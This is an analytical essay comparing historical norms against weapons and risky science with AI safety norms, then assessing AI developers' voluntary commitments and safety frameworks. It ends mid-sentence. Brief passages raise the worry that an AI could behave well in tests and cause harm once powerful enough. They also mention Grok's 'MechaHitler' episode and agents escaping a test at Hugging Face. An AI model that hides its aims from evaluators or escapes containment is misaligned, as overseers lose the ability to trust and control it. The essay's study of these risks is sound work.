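Fear of retaliation can explain more of these cases than it first appears to. Goddard and Larkin (2025), in *Nuclear Shibboleths*, note that a non-nuclear enemy may have a nuclear-armed ally, and that a leader may hesitate to set a precedent others could follow in a later crisis. An article on the defence policy website War on the Rocks accepts that a taboo almost certainly exists but argues that national interest and domestic politics matter much more. It attributes restraint in the Cuban missile crisis to each side's vulnerability to the other.

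The nuclear taboo also never faced its hardest test. The major powers did not fight one another directly on a large scale after 1945, and the United States arguably never had to choose between using nuclear weapons and losing something vital. Tannenwald accordingly claims only that the record of non-use cannot be explained without the taboo, not that the taboo explains most of it, and she allows that luck may have played a part.

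Part of the disagreement is about labels. A leader who holds back because breaking a norm would encourage others to break it is reasoning like the developers in the repeated game. He acts out of self-interest, but his restraint depends on a norm that he expects others to respect.

### Would the public object?

If leaders hold back from using nuclear weapons because they fear the public's reaction, the strength of the public's aversion matters. Sagan and Valentino (2017) tested that aversion with a survey experiment in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*. Older polls had not asked people to weigh the lives of foreign civilians against those of American soldiers, though their results seemed encouraging. In August 1945, 85% of Americans approved of the atomic bombings, but only 46% thought they were right in 2015.

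Stanford News' *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president's use of nuclear weapons* (2017) describes a July 2015 experiment in which a representative sample of Americans read an invented news story. In the story, Iran attacked a US warship and Congress declared war. The president could send troops to march on Tehran, which would kill many Americans, or drop a nuclear weapon on an Iranian city to try to end the war. Sagan reported that 60% would approve of killing 2 million Iranian civilians to prevent an invasion that might kill 20,000 American soldiers.

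War on the Rocks reports that people preferred the ground invasion when an air strike would kill 2 million civilians, but preferred the air strike, nuclear or conventional, when it would kill 100,000. At least 59% would support a president who ordered any of the strikes, even if they would have chosen differently. The headline approval figure therefore partly measures loyalty to a president who has already decided.

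Goddard and Larkin describe further experiments with mixed results. Sagan, Valentino and a colleague found similar attitudes in Britain, France and Israel. Carpenter and Montgomery repeated an earlier experiment by the same team, adding questions about norms and international law, and found that norms against targeting civilians significantly restrained people. In other studies, support for a nuclear strike fell after people read about its disadvantages.

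Leaders decide whether to use these weapons, so they may be strongly averse to using them even if voters are only weakly averse. Leaders may also expect more outrage from voters than they would meet, just as the landlords misjudged other landlords. A norm that depends on such a mistake can last a long time, but it is fragile, because one leader who broke it and met little outrage would show everyone that the expectation was wrong.

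### The arms race went on

Nuclear arsenals grew along with the taboo. Tannenwald writes that by the 1980s the world had nearly 70,000 nuclear weapons, and their owners had detailed plans for using them. The taboo never forbade building nuclear weapons or preparing to fire them, and the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty allowed five states to keep theirs until they had all disarmed. Goddard and Larkin report that practically all nuclear states are modernising their forces, and that Vladimir Putin has made nuclear threats since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

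The nuclear case supports the idea that a norm can stop rivals from doing one specific thing, but not the idea that rivalry fades as norms mature.

The nuclear taboo also redirected some of the competition. Price and Tannenwald argue that it pushed the United States to develop advanced conventional weapons that leaders would feel free to use. In 1991 the American-led coalition kept to the taboo but bombed Iraqi forces with fuel-air explosives, which military officials compared to a small nuclear blast. It also attacked Iraq's electricity and water systems, which led to vast numbers of civilian deaths from disease and shortages.

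### Poison gas

The norm against chemical weapons started in 1899, when governments at a conference in The Hague agreed to a treaty banning shells that spread asphyxiating gas. Nobody had yet developed such shells, and according to Price and Tannenwald, the delegates agreed largely because they thought the ban unimportant. The ban did not prevent gas warfare in the First World War, when Germany released chlorine from cylinders and argued that gas was no crueller than blowing soldiers to pieces.

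The ban on gas revived partly by accident. After the First World War, chemical companies and military gas departments in Britain and the United States exaggerated the danger of gas, hoping to win tariffs and protect their budgets, but they frightened people into wanting a ban. At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, a committee of experts recommended forbidding gas only against cities and other large groups of civilians, but Charles Evans Hughes, the US Secretary of State, pushed through a complete ban on first use. The resulting treaty never took effect, but its clause on gas became the basis of the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned the use of chemical weapons in war.

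In the Second World War, the armies fighting in Europe did not use gas in battle. Historians usually give three reasons: each side threatened to retaliate, governments and the public abhorred gas, and the armies were unprepared to use it. Price and Tannenwald argue that the norm against gas also explains why the armies were unprepared, since moral and legal opposition had kept gas from becoming a standard weapon. Their strongest example is the Pacific, where the United States did not gas Japanese troops in island tunnels, though it could have done so without fear of retaliation.

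Sceptics say armies simply had little use for gas, which drifts with the wind and is awkward to transport. Price and Tannenwald reply that military planners often rated it highly and that it would have been enormously useful at Dunkirk or on D-Day. But they also say soldiers can defend themselves against gas better than against any other recent offensive weapon. A weapon that a prepared enemy can defend against is surely easier to give up than one that decides wars.

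The best-known breaches fit the sceptical view quite well. Italy gassed Ethiopians in 1935–36, Iraq used gas in its war with Iran in the 1980s, and Syrians died in a gas attack in 2013. In each case the victims had little protection and little ability to retaliate in kind. Yet the French in Indochina and Algeria also faced weak opponents and did not use gas. Fear and usefulness don't explain that restraint, so the norm probably contributed to it.

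The norm also protected some victims more than others. The 1899 declaration bound its signatories only in wars among themselves, and people came to see it as a rule for "civilised" countries. Italy defended its conduct by claiming that Ethiopia did not deserve to be called civilised. Iraq denied using gas until the last year of its war, when its foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, told critics that they were "living on a civilized continent".

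### Does a denial show that the norm works?

By 2013 most states had also joined the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which bans possessing chemical weapons and provides for inspections, but Syria had not. *The World's Red Line* (Price, 2013) called that August's attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, the first major deadly chemical attack in armed conflict in some 25 years.

Writing that October, Price (2013) argued that the attack was reinforcing the taboo against chemical weapons. Both sides in Syria denied responsibility, governments and the public were outraged, and Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. E-International Relations' *Syria and the Future of the Chemical Weapon Taboo* lists facts that are harder to reconcile with this view. The United States, France and Britain discussed punitive strikes but did not carry them out. The UN Security Council could not agree on a process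 for assigning blame. Chemical atrocities continued, and many of those involved were unlikely to be prosecuted.

When a government denies using chemical weapons, it shows that a norm exists, because nobody bothers to deny something acceptable. But the denial doesn't show that the norm restrains anyone. If obedience and concealed disobedience both count as evidence that the taboo works, hardly anything could count against it. A fairer test is whether the attacks stopped, and in Syria they did not. The norm seems to have made the consequences of using gas worse, but not enough to stop a government fighting for survival.

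### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbade states to make or keep biological weapons. The United States had already ended its own programme in 1969, so the treaty did not cause that decision. Britain, which had also given up its weapons, wrote the original draft. According to congressional testimony titled *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), the Americans and Soviets then removed two of its main provisions, a ban on research and a system of on-site inspections. American officials thought the Soviet Union was unlikely to accept inspections, and the US negotiator called the result a "gentleman's agreement" (Cross, 2021).

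The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention while starting a massive expansion of its weapons programme, and it violated the treaty for nearly two decades. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* calls the programme by far the largest and most sophisticated ever. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, counts five military facilities and nearly 50 other institutes, which worked under the cover of the health and agriculture ministries, the Academy of Sciences and a supposedly civilian drug-making complex called Biopreparat.

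American deception may have made matters worse. According to a history by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, reported in Bangor Daily News (2012), US intelligence spread false stories that the American programme was secretly continuing. Soviet leaders believed them and appear to have increased production of an anthrax weapon in response. Bicchieri's theory predicts this failure when people stop believing that others comply. Inspections might have exposed the Soviet programme and convinced Soviet leaders that the American one had ended.

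Even inspectors would have had trouble, because much of the equipment and expertise used to make medicines can also be used to make weapons. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Russia Biological Overview* says that Western officials still have concerns about Russia's compliance. Russia denies having a biological weapons programme.

### Seven months without some experiments

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by splicing DNA from one organism into another. Some worried that bacteria with dangerous new genes might escape from a laboratory. In April 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg met seven other scientists to discuss the hazards, and on 26 July they published an open letter asking colleagues to postpone the experiments that seemed most dangerous, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or inserting DNA from tumour viruses.

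Many scientists protested the voluntary pause in recombinant DNA experiments, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* says that everyone observed it, and that it was the first such moratorium in the history of science. Seven months into the pause, in February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California, where AI researchers drafted their own principles in 2017. The biologists agreed to resume most of the work under precautions matched to the estimated danger, and to keep deferring the riskiest experiments. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines that its grant holders had to follow or risk losing their funding.

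The 1974 pause required little sacrifice because it was temporary, left other research open, and put hardly any money at stake. Genentech, the first company founded to exploit recombinant DNA, didn't open until 1976, so there were no investors to complain that a competitor was getting ahead. Scientists who complied did risk losing priority for a discovery, but a rival would have had to publish a forbidden experiment to get credit for it, which would have revealed the breach. Academic biologists usually can't profit from secret work the way a company can.

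Nobody knows how many laboratories would have attempted those experiments within seven months, so the letter's effect is uncertain. Its success is good evidence that a small group of professionals can hold back briefly when they give up little by doing so. It is much weaker evidence that a group with shareholders would do the same, or that a pause could last for years.

### The gene-edited babies

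In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls as embryos to protect them from HIV. He had used CRISPR-Cas9, a tool for altering DNA. Scientists in China and abroad condemned him almost immediately. A court later found that he had knowingly broken Chinese regulations and ethical principles, Chemistry World reported. The court also found that he and his collaborators had forged ethical review documents, according to Reuters' *Chinese court sentences 'gene-editing' scientist to three years in prison*.

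On 30 December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced the gene-editing scientist He Jiankui to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000. It also sentenced two collaborators. According to MIT Technology Review, he may never work in reproductive medicine again. Makowski reports in *China Sentences Gene-Editing Scientist to Three Years in Jail* that there were three edited babies and that he was out of prison by April 2022.

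Other scientists had no power to punish He Jiankui for creating gene-edited babies beyond shaming him, so imprisoning him was left to the state. Both responded after the children were born, when no punishment could reverse the edits. The court found that he had acted "in the pursuit of personal fame and gain", according to Times Higher Education's *Researcher behind ‘gene-edited babies’ given prison sentence* (2019). The desire for fame tempted him to break the norm, but it also led him to announce what he had done. Someone who wanted only private profit, or who worked for a government that approved, could have kept quiet.

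### Why some lines held better than others

Whether a norm restrains rival states and scientists seems to depend on how clear it is, whether others would notice a violation, what violators stand to gain, and whether anyone can punish them.

| Norm | Clear line? | Would others notice a breach? | What a violator could gain | Who could punish it | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No first use of nuclear weapons | Yes | At once | Perhaps victory, at the risk of retaliation | Other nuclear states and the public | No use in war since 1945 |
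| No use of poison gas | Yes | Usually, but they may not agree who did it | An advantage over unprotected people | Other states, unreliably | Several serious breaches |
| No making of biological weapons | Blurred by legitimate research | Rarely | A secret arsenal | Nobody reliably | Soviet cheating for nearly two decades |
| Pause on recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Fairly clear | On publication | A short lead in research | Colleagues | No known breach |
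| No gene-edited babies | Yes | Only if someone talks | Fame | Courts | Three babies |

A clear line between permitted and forbidden weapons need not match how much harm they do. The bomb dropped on Hiroshima caused less destruction than the firebombing of Tokyo a few months earlier, and some modern nuclear weapons are small. A rule of "no nuclear weapons" is still easier to keep than "only small ones", because nobody has to argue over how small is small enough. Hughes's complete ban on gas had the same advantage over the experts' narrower proposal.

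New technology can reopen debate over whether a weapon is acceptable. Goddard and Larkin find that the effect of accurate, low-yield nuclear weapons on restraint depends on the reason for that restraint. Greater accuracy changes nothing if people object to nuclear weapons as such. But if they object to the slaughter of civilians, a weapon that seems to spare civilians may become acceptable, and its supporters could even cite the norm against killing them as a reason to use it.

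Noticing a breach helps only if somebody acts on it, as Syria showed.

The nuclear taboo seems to fit the rule that norms survive best when states give up little by following them, even though nuclear weapons are so powerful. Retaliation makes using them against a nuclear rival much less attractive, and the United States had other ways to fight its wars with weaker enemies. Price and Tannenwald would object that the United States developed some of those alternatives because of the taboo. That is plausible for the 1991 war but less so for the Korean War, when the norm was still new.

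Five cases are too few to show which feature matters most, especially as the features tend to occur together. The biological convention, for example, lacked a clear line, a way to notice cheating and a reliable punishment, so its failure can't show which of the three would have saved it. The cases also involve governments and established scientists, most of whom want to be seen as legitimate, whereas many terrorists do not.

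Norms may also form too late to prevent AI from doing irreversible harm. It took ninety-four years to get from the Hague declaration to a chemical weapons treaty with inspections, and gas killed soldiers and civilians in several wars in between. The pause on recombinant DNA research came before any known injury, but the nuclear taboo began to emerge only after two bombs had killed more than 100,000 people. The taboo was not established until the 1960s, and American leaders seriously considered using nuclear weapons several times before then.

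## Do the historical comparisons fit AI?

Most norms that restrained states and companies took decades to form, and many followed disasters. Norms in AI could form the same way if developers have as much time, survive their early mistakes, expect to keep sharing the market, and remain a small, stable group.

Narayanan and Kapoor make the best-known case that AI will follow the pattern of earlier technologies. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they call AI "normal technology", like electricity and the internet, and argue that its effects may be profound but will arrive over decades. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that AI would begin improving itself in a loop within two to ten years, and would then become capable enough to make such comparisons useless.

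### Decades for norms, years for AI

Suppose we date the start of AI norms to 2017, when the Asilomar principles appeared. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint essay by both camps published in Asterisk in November 2025, three AI Futures forecasters gave 2030, 2033 and 2035 as their median dates for "strong AGI". They meant AI that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and cheaper. Hindustan Times' *India’s strategic blueprint, challenging AI’s financial sustainability* (2026) reports that the computer scientist Stuart Russell said the heads of major AI companies expect AGI between 2027 and 2030.

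On those dates, a safety norm would have between ten and eighteen years to mature. Steamboats, aviation and chemicals each took about 20 years or more to get binding rules or outside checks. The nuclear operators and the biologists moved much faster, but in unusually favourable conditions. Counting from Three Mile Island also makes the nuclear industry look faster than it was, because American utilities had been running reactors since the late 1950s.

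Events in AI move much faster. OpenAI released o1, its first model built to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek had mastered the same approach and released its own model (Arbel and Tokson, 2026, *The AI Race Isn't Real*).

In May 2026 Google claimed that a team of AI agents had built an entire operating system from a single prompt for about $900. Kapoor and Narayanan, writing with three colleagues, criticized this claim. They pointed out that the prompt was many thousands of lines long, and that Google published neither the code nor the logs, so outsiders could not check whether the agents had copied an existing system. But they accepted that the experiment added to growing evidence that agents can work on certain kinds of task for very long periods with little or no human help.

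That concession costs Narayanan and Kapoor less than it might seem to, because their argument never relied on slow invention.

### Does slow adoption leave time for norms?

Narayanan and Kapoor divide progress into stages. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people adopt them, and eventually organisations and laws change to make good use of them. They think AI's benefits and harms come mainly from the later stages, which are slow. Factories took nearly forty years after Edison's first power station to show clear gains from electricity, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and how people worked in them.

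"AI as Normal Technology" argues that adoption is slowest where mistakes are most serious. It cites a list of about 50 uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, most of which relied on decades-old statistical techniques. Caution about newer methods is often justified. A tool for detecting sepsis seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It partly relied on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

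The AI Futures Project objects that this evidence describes the most cautious users, while the boldest determine how quickly AI spreads. Hospitals may take years to approve a sepsis tool, but one study found that 76% of doctors already used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, mostly without involving their institutions. Another found that the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

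In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor replied that such figures count anyone who has used AI, whatever they used it for. Most doctors in an American Medical Association survey used AI, but that included transcribing dictated notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. That is so far below 76% that the two surveys can't have measured the same behaviour. The 12% figure is more useful here because it describes a specific use.

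Business data from 2026 also support the slow view. Arab News' *The long road to a post-AI world* cites a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in 97 countries, in which only 37% said that AI contributed to their operating profits. Fortune (2026) reported in July that, according to Goldman Sachs, companies appeared to be investing in reorganising work more slowly than they did during the computer boom of the 1990s. Goldman thought the lag was real even allowing for spending that official statistics may miss. These findings test Narayanan and Kapoor's claim only indirectly, because neither isolates high-stakes uses and a company can use AI heavily without profiting from it.

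The larger difficulty is that some of the people who matter most do not have to wait for businesses to reorganise. AI developers can use a new model in their own research the day it works, and few regulations restrict this. In a second essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, from May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan write that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". For misuse, they therefore rely on a different argument, about whether defenders can strengthen their systems in time.

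Slow adoption therefore gives hospitals, banks and courts time to develop norms about using AI, but it gives much less time for norms about developing AI or keeping it from criminals. It may also delay the experience that norms grow from, since an industry that barely uses a technology has few accidents to learn from. Where adoption is slow for safety reasons, Narayanan and Kapoor often credit regulators, such as the US agency that approves medical devices. In those cases, norms could have time to form because of the law.

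### Learning from accidents that people survive

More than 200 steamboats exploded before Congress passed a law that worked. Each explosion, though dreadful, left most of the country unharmed and able to try something else. An industry can't learn this way if its first major failure is irreversible.

Suppose an industry needs ten serious accidents before its safety norm matures, and each accident has a 5% chance of being irreversible. Its chance of avoiding an irreversible one is 0.95^10, or about 60%. If the risk per accident is 20%, that chance falls to about 11%. Faster learning can partly make up for the greater danger, since an industry that needed only two accidents would still have a 64% chance at the higher risk.

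The AI Futures Project believes the biggest risk is losing control of AI that is far more capable than people, and that with this risk "we get exactly one chance". An AI system might behave well in tests and early use, and do harm only once it had enough power to succeed. A clean record would then be weak evidence that the system was safe, and the methods that controlled weaker systems might fail on a stronger one.

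The AI Futures Project also distrusts arguments that a catastrophe is unlikely because catastrophes have been rare. In March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen divided people thinking about the new coronavirus into "growthers", who extrapolated its rapid spread, and "base-raters", who noted that the world seldom changes that fast. The growthers were right. One case proves little, and the project acknowledges scares that came to nothing, such as the one over Halley's Comet in 1910. But the example shows that a long quiet period is poor evidence about something growing exponentially.

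Narayanan and Kapoor expect smaller failures to come before larger ones, because organisations don't hand important decisions to a system until it has handled less important ones well. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its makers would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception by AI as an engineering problem, and point out that developers can help detect it by examining a system's internal workings and using other AI.

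Finance offers an example of learning from a failure in time to prepare for the next one. In the Flash Crash of 2010, share prices plunged within minutes, and automated high-frequency trading probably played a part. The crash led to new curbs, including circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too sharply. Markets recovered, and the lesson was useful because the next crash was likely to resemble this one.

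AI has had warnings as well. The AI Futures Project cites the social media site X, which in 2025 released an untested update to its chatbot, Grok, that began calling itself "MechaHitler". The company took Grok offline briefly and then restored it, and millions of people went on asking it factual questions. The incident partly supports both sides. The failure was early, public and survivable, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, but it happened because a major company skipped the careful testing they assume. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was a more serious warning because agents escaped a test, which is closer to the failure that people fear most.

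Warnings help only if they come before the irreversible failure, resemble it closely enough to teach something, and reach the other developers. People can control whether the last condition is met, and a lesson can't become an industry norm if it stays inside one company. In their joint Asterisk essay, both camps agreed that evaluations would often fail to detect misaligned AI, that companies should report safety incidents publicly, and that rapid improvement in secret would be dangerous.

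### Is there a finish line?

A company that expects to share a market for decades has a reason to protect its reputation. Suppose cutting corners on a model would earn a developer an extra $1 billion this year but cost it $200 million in lost business every year afterwards. Over thirty years it would lose $6 billion, ignoring interest, so it would do better to be careful. If it expected the contest to be over in two years, it would lose only $400 million and might well cut corners. A developer that believes one company will soon gain a decisive lead therefore has the same incentive as a player who knows which round of the repeated game is the last.

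The US government has described its rivalry with China as a contest of the second kind. Its AI Action Plan, titled "Winning the Race", sets dominance as the goal. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, has said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

Arbel and Tokson, two law professors, argue that the space race ended when someone reached the Moon, but this race has no such end because military AI capabilities keep accumulating. Neither country could win permanently without conquering the other, crippling its research or threatening to annihilate it. Knowledge also spreads, so a developer that speeds up tends to speed up its rivals too. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. Rivals also train their own models on a leader's outputs, a practice known as distillation.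 Anthropic says that three Chinese companies did this with its models, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges.

Commercial leads seem fragile too. Arbel and Tokson write that the top-ranked companies change places every month, and that AI products show few of the network effects that make it hard to leave a social media site. They accept that there are good arguments on both sides about whether a company could build a lasting advantage.

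Arbel and Tokson say that leaders in stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process for printing the most advanced chips, stayed ahead for decades. But they argue that those leads depend on factories, vast investment and practical know-how, whereas advances in AI spread through papers, public access to models and researchers who change jobs. Their argument is persuasive about AI methods but less so about the computing power needed to run them, which also depends on factories and vast investment.

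Self-improving AI is a more serious objection. Capability can be treated, very crudely, as a single number. If it doubles once a year, a leader whose rival always stays four months behind is about 26% ahead. If self-improvement makes it double every month, the same four months give the leader sixteen times the rival's capability. The leader could then have time to do something decisive even if knowledge leaked as fast as it does now.

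Arbel and Tokson doubt that AI improvement would become explosive, because technologies usually bring diminishing returns and developers would run short of hardware and electricity. They concede that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, could bring enormous strategic advantages, but they answer that building it before anyone can make it safe would be reckless. That is a good reason not to race, but it doesn't show that no one could win by building it first.

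Governments can also race toward a finish line that doesn't exist. If each treats the other's investment as a threat and responds by investing more, each will seem to confirm the other's belief that they are in a race. Persuading both sides that there is no finish line could therefore encourage restraint, even while experts disagree about whether there is one.

Narayanan and Kapoor are less worried about rivalry between countries. They argue that a country that regulates AI products badly will suffer most of the accidents itself, and so has little reason to lower its standards. They say countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations, because the harm from an unsafe power station falls mostly on the country that built it. But they explicitly leave out military AI, which the AI Futures Project considers a crucial omission because the American military depends on models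 from civilian companies. In 2025 the Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. The comparison with nuclear power is therefore too optimistic for frontier developers, since a government that wants their models for its armed forces has a reason not to slow them down, whatever it thinks about accidents at home.

### Who else can join?

The nuclear operators' mutual inspections worked in a small group whose members hardly changed. Frontier developers are also few, but they can't keep others out. As a newcomer, OpenAI used Google's published work to overtake it, and the next newcomer may not share the incumbents' standards.

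Control of nuclear weapons has relied on the difficulty of obtaining enriched uranium. In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AI has no equivalent bottleneck. The core techniques are well known, and rival states can match frontier capabilities within months. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are also only months behind the best closed ones. Limits on chip exports may slow some competitors, but a breakthrough that made training much cheaper could make those limits ineffective.

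Business leaders outside the frontier companies may see little point in trying to close the field. The Indian Express' *India will be leader in AI diffusion at scale* (2026) reports that Nandan Nilekani, chairman of the technology company Infosys, said AI will have a huge number of producers and that nobody can "bottle this technology". Infosys stands to gain from cheap and plentiful models, so he is not neutral, but he described a real obstacle to any norm that depends on everyone joining.

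Still, a norm among the leaders could be worth having. The AI Futures Project expects corporate AI to reach dangerous levels well before open-source AI does, so the few leading companies would face each new danger first. If they restrict a model that is unusually good at finding security flaws, and an open-weight model matches it six months later, defenders will have had six months to repair their systems. Hospitals and small government agencies could do a lot in that time if someone paid for the work. But the restriction would delay misuse, not prevent it, and the leaders would have to do the same for every new capability.

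### Which differences are facts, and which are forecasts?

The two camps disagree less about the present than their titles suggest. In their joint Asterisk essay, they agreed that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI arrives, and that it would stop being one if companies developed and deployed strong AGI within the next decade. They also agreed that strong AGI probably won't arrive before 2029. Narayanan and Kapoor think that building it would require long experience in the real world, which would limit progress. The AI Futures forecasters think that AI research done by AI could remove most of those limits.

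| Difference from earlier technologies | What people knew by late 2026 | What depends on a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Most earlier norms took decades, and businesses are reorganising around AI slowly | When AI will be able to do nearly everything people do, if ever |
| Accidents | AI has failed publicly without causing a catastrophe | Whether an irreversible failure would resemble the earlier ones |
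| The prize | Rivals copy major advances within months, and the US government calls AI a race | Whether self-improvement could make a short lead decisive |
| Entry | Open-weight models are months behind the frontier | Whether newcomers will be able to afford frontier training |

In the joint essay, both camps also gave a checkable sign of the normal period. They wrote that until strong AGI, AI would mostly be a tool and would not be able to operate autonomously for long periods. Six months later, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged mounting evidence of agents working autonomously for long periods on some tasks. Those tasks were mostly in software, where a computer can often check the work, so this is far from proof that strong AGI is near. But it is a reason to give the faster forecasts more weight than they deserved in 2025. In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor had already conceded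 that their whole thesis might be wrong, and more likely so if AI achieved recursive self-improvement.

If the slower forecasts are right, the industrial comparisons fit hospitals, airlines and banks quite well, since they adopt AI gradually and answer to regulators. The comparisons still fit frontier developers badly, because military demand, fast copying and attackers who don't have to wait for approval already exist. These pressures would remain even if strong AGI were fifty years away.

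## Have AI developers kept their safety commitments under competition?

Frontier AI developers already face pressure to move fast, both from rivals who copy each other within months and from armed forces that want the latest models. They have also made public safety promises since 2023, so their record is a direct test of whether a safety norm has spread among them and whether it holds when keeping it puts them at a competitive disadvantage.

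The first major set of safety commitments came in July 2023, when seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, made eight promises to the White House. These included testing their models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights from theft and reporting publicly on what their models could and couldn't do. (Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief who copied them could run the model without the developer's safeguards.) Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple signed in July 2024. The commitments carried no penalties, and the companies presented them as a stopgap until regulation covered the same issues.

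### How safety frameworks spread

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, an early safety framework (a company's written plan for managing catastrophic risks). The policy consisted mainly of if-then promises. For example, if a model could help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would have to introduce stricter protection against misuse and theft.

Anthropic hoped this would start a race to the top. Anthropic (2026) later explained that it wanted other companies to introduce similar policies, which might then become industry standards or shape laws. This could work for several reasons. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that a developer that adopts a specific safeguard makes it harder for rivals to call that safeguard impractical. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams,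 Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) adds that a reputation for safety may attract customers, partners and staff, and give a company more say over future regulation.

Anthropic credits its policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks "within a few months". OpenAI did so before the end of 2023. Google DeepMind published its framework eight months after Anthropic, a few days before a May 2024 summit in Seoul where leading developers promised governments they would write such frameworks. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in February 2025, 17 months after Anthropic. *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that month, predicted that several more would follow within a week as companies tried to appear to meet the Seoul commitments before a summit in Paris.

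Williams and colleagues counted thirteen organisations with safety frameworks by October 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine leading developers the following summer, and four still had no framework: DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud in China, and Mistral in France.

This was quick by the standards of the steamboat industry but slow for AI, since OpenAI released its first reasoning model and DeepSeek matched it during those 17 months. The timing also suggests that government deadlines did more than competition to bring in the later companies. A race to the top gives developers a reason to raise their standards, but it may not be enough to persuade those least interested in safety.

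### Did companies do what they told the White House?

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using a method inspired by the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on how much they disclose. Two researchers separately scored each of the 16 companies, based on public evidence up to the end of 2024 that it had done what it promised. They agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 answers, and the whole team discussed the rest.

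On average, companies satisfied 53% of the questions. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed a year after the first group.

The companies did best at reporting what their models could do, which all 16 did. Such disclosure helps sales. They did worst at showing that they protected model weights from theft, where eleven scored zero and the average was 17%. (Wang and colleagues also give this average as 22.9%, but their scores for individual companies imply 17%.) Both results fit the idea that competition rewards only the kinds of safety customers notice.

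However, a zero means only that Wang and colleagues found no public evidence. A company may guard its weights well without saying so, partly because describing the defences could help a thief. Some of the companies that scored zero hardly develop models. Other scores were generous. Companies that make no audio or image models automatically satisfied the questions about watermarking them. Meta got credit for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some exploitation. The 53% is a rough measure of documented effort, and the true rate of compliance could be higher or lower.

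The scores also don't show that the promises changed companies' behaviour, since companies may have promised what they were already doing. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group scored higher because the commitments were a better fit with its ordinary business practices.

The six highest-scoring companies are all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. Members averaged 74% and other companies 41%. In the chemical industry's voluntary programme, by contrast, heavier polluters were more likely to join. But the six are also some of the richest companies in the field, and all of them belong to the first group of signatories, so membership may have done little to raise their scores.

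### How much do the promises ask?

A company can easily keep a promise that demands very little. Stelling and colleagues, who work at the non-profit SaferAI, compared twelve safety frameworks with established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They used 65 criteria, covering how a company identifies risks, decides how much risk is acceptable, reduces risk and makes sure somebody is responsible.

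Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, and the Canadian developer Cohere's scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They also calculated that a company would score 54% if it matched the best existing practice among the twelve on each criterion. A typical developer could therefore triple its score by copying its peers. If the race to the top were strong, developers would presumably have copied more of one another's good ideas by then.

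The gap was widest in governance, where the best existing practices would earn 75% and the median score was 20%. A lack of scientific knowledge doesn't explain that gap well, because other industries have long known how to appoint an executive responsible for risk or have internal auditors check that staff follow the rules. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Part of the reason may be that people in these positions can tell a chief executive that a product isn't ready.

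Most of the frameworks also use phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions like pausing development. Such wording can be sensible when nobody knows what the next model will do. But a company that promises to consider a pause can keep that promise by considering it briefly and then continuing development.

Anthropic's scores of 80% and 34% are compatible because they measure different things. Wang and colleagues measured whether companies could show that they had kept some fairly modest promises, while Stelling and colleagues measured how far companies' promises fell short of what older industries expect. Stelling and colleagues scored only the written frameworks, so a company's conduct could be better or worse.

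### Are the grades getting better?

The Future of Life Institute has graded developers several times, which makes it the best of these sources for spotting a trend. For the summer 2026 edition, it gathered evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators, including safety tests, harm to users, whistleblowing policies and plans for controlling much more capable AI. Seven outside experts then graded the companies:

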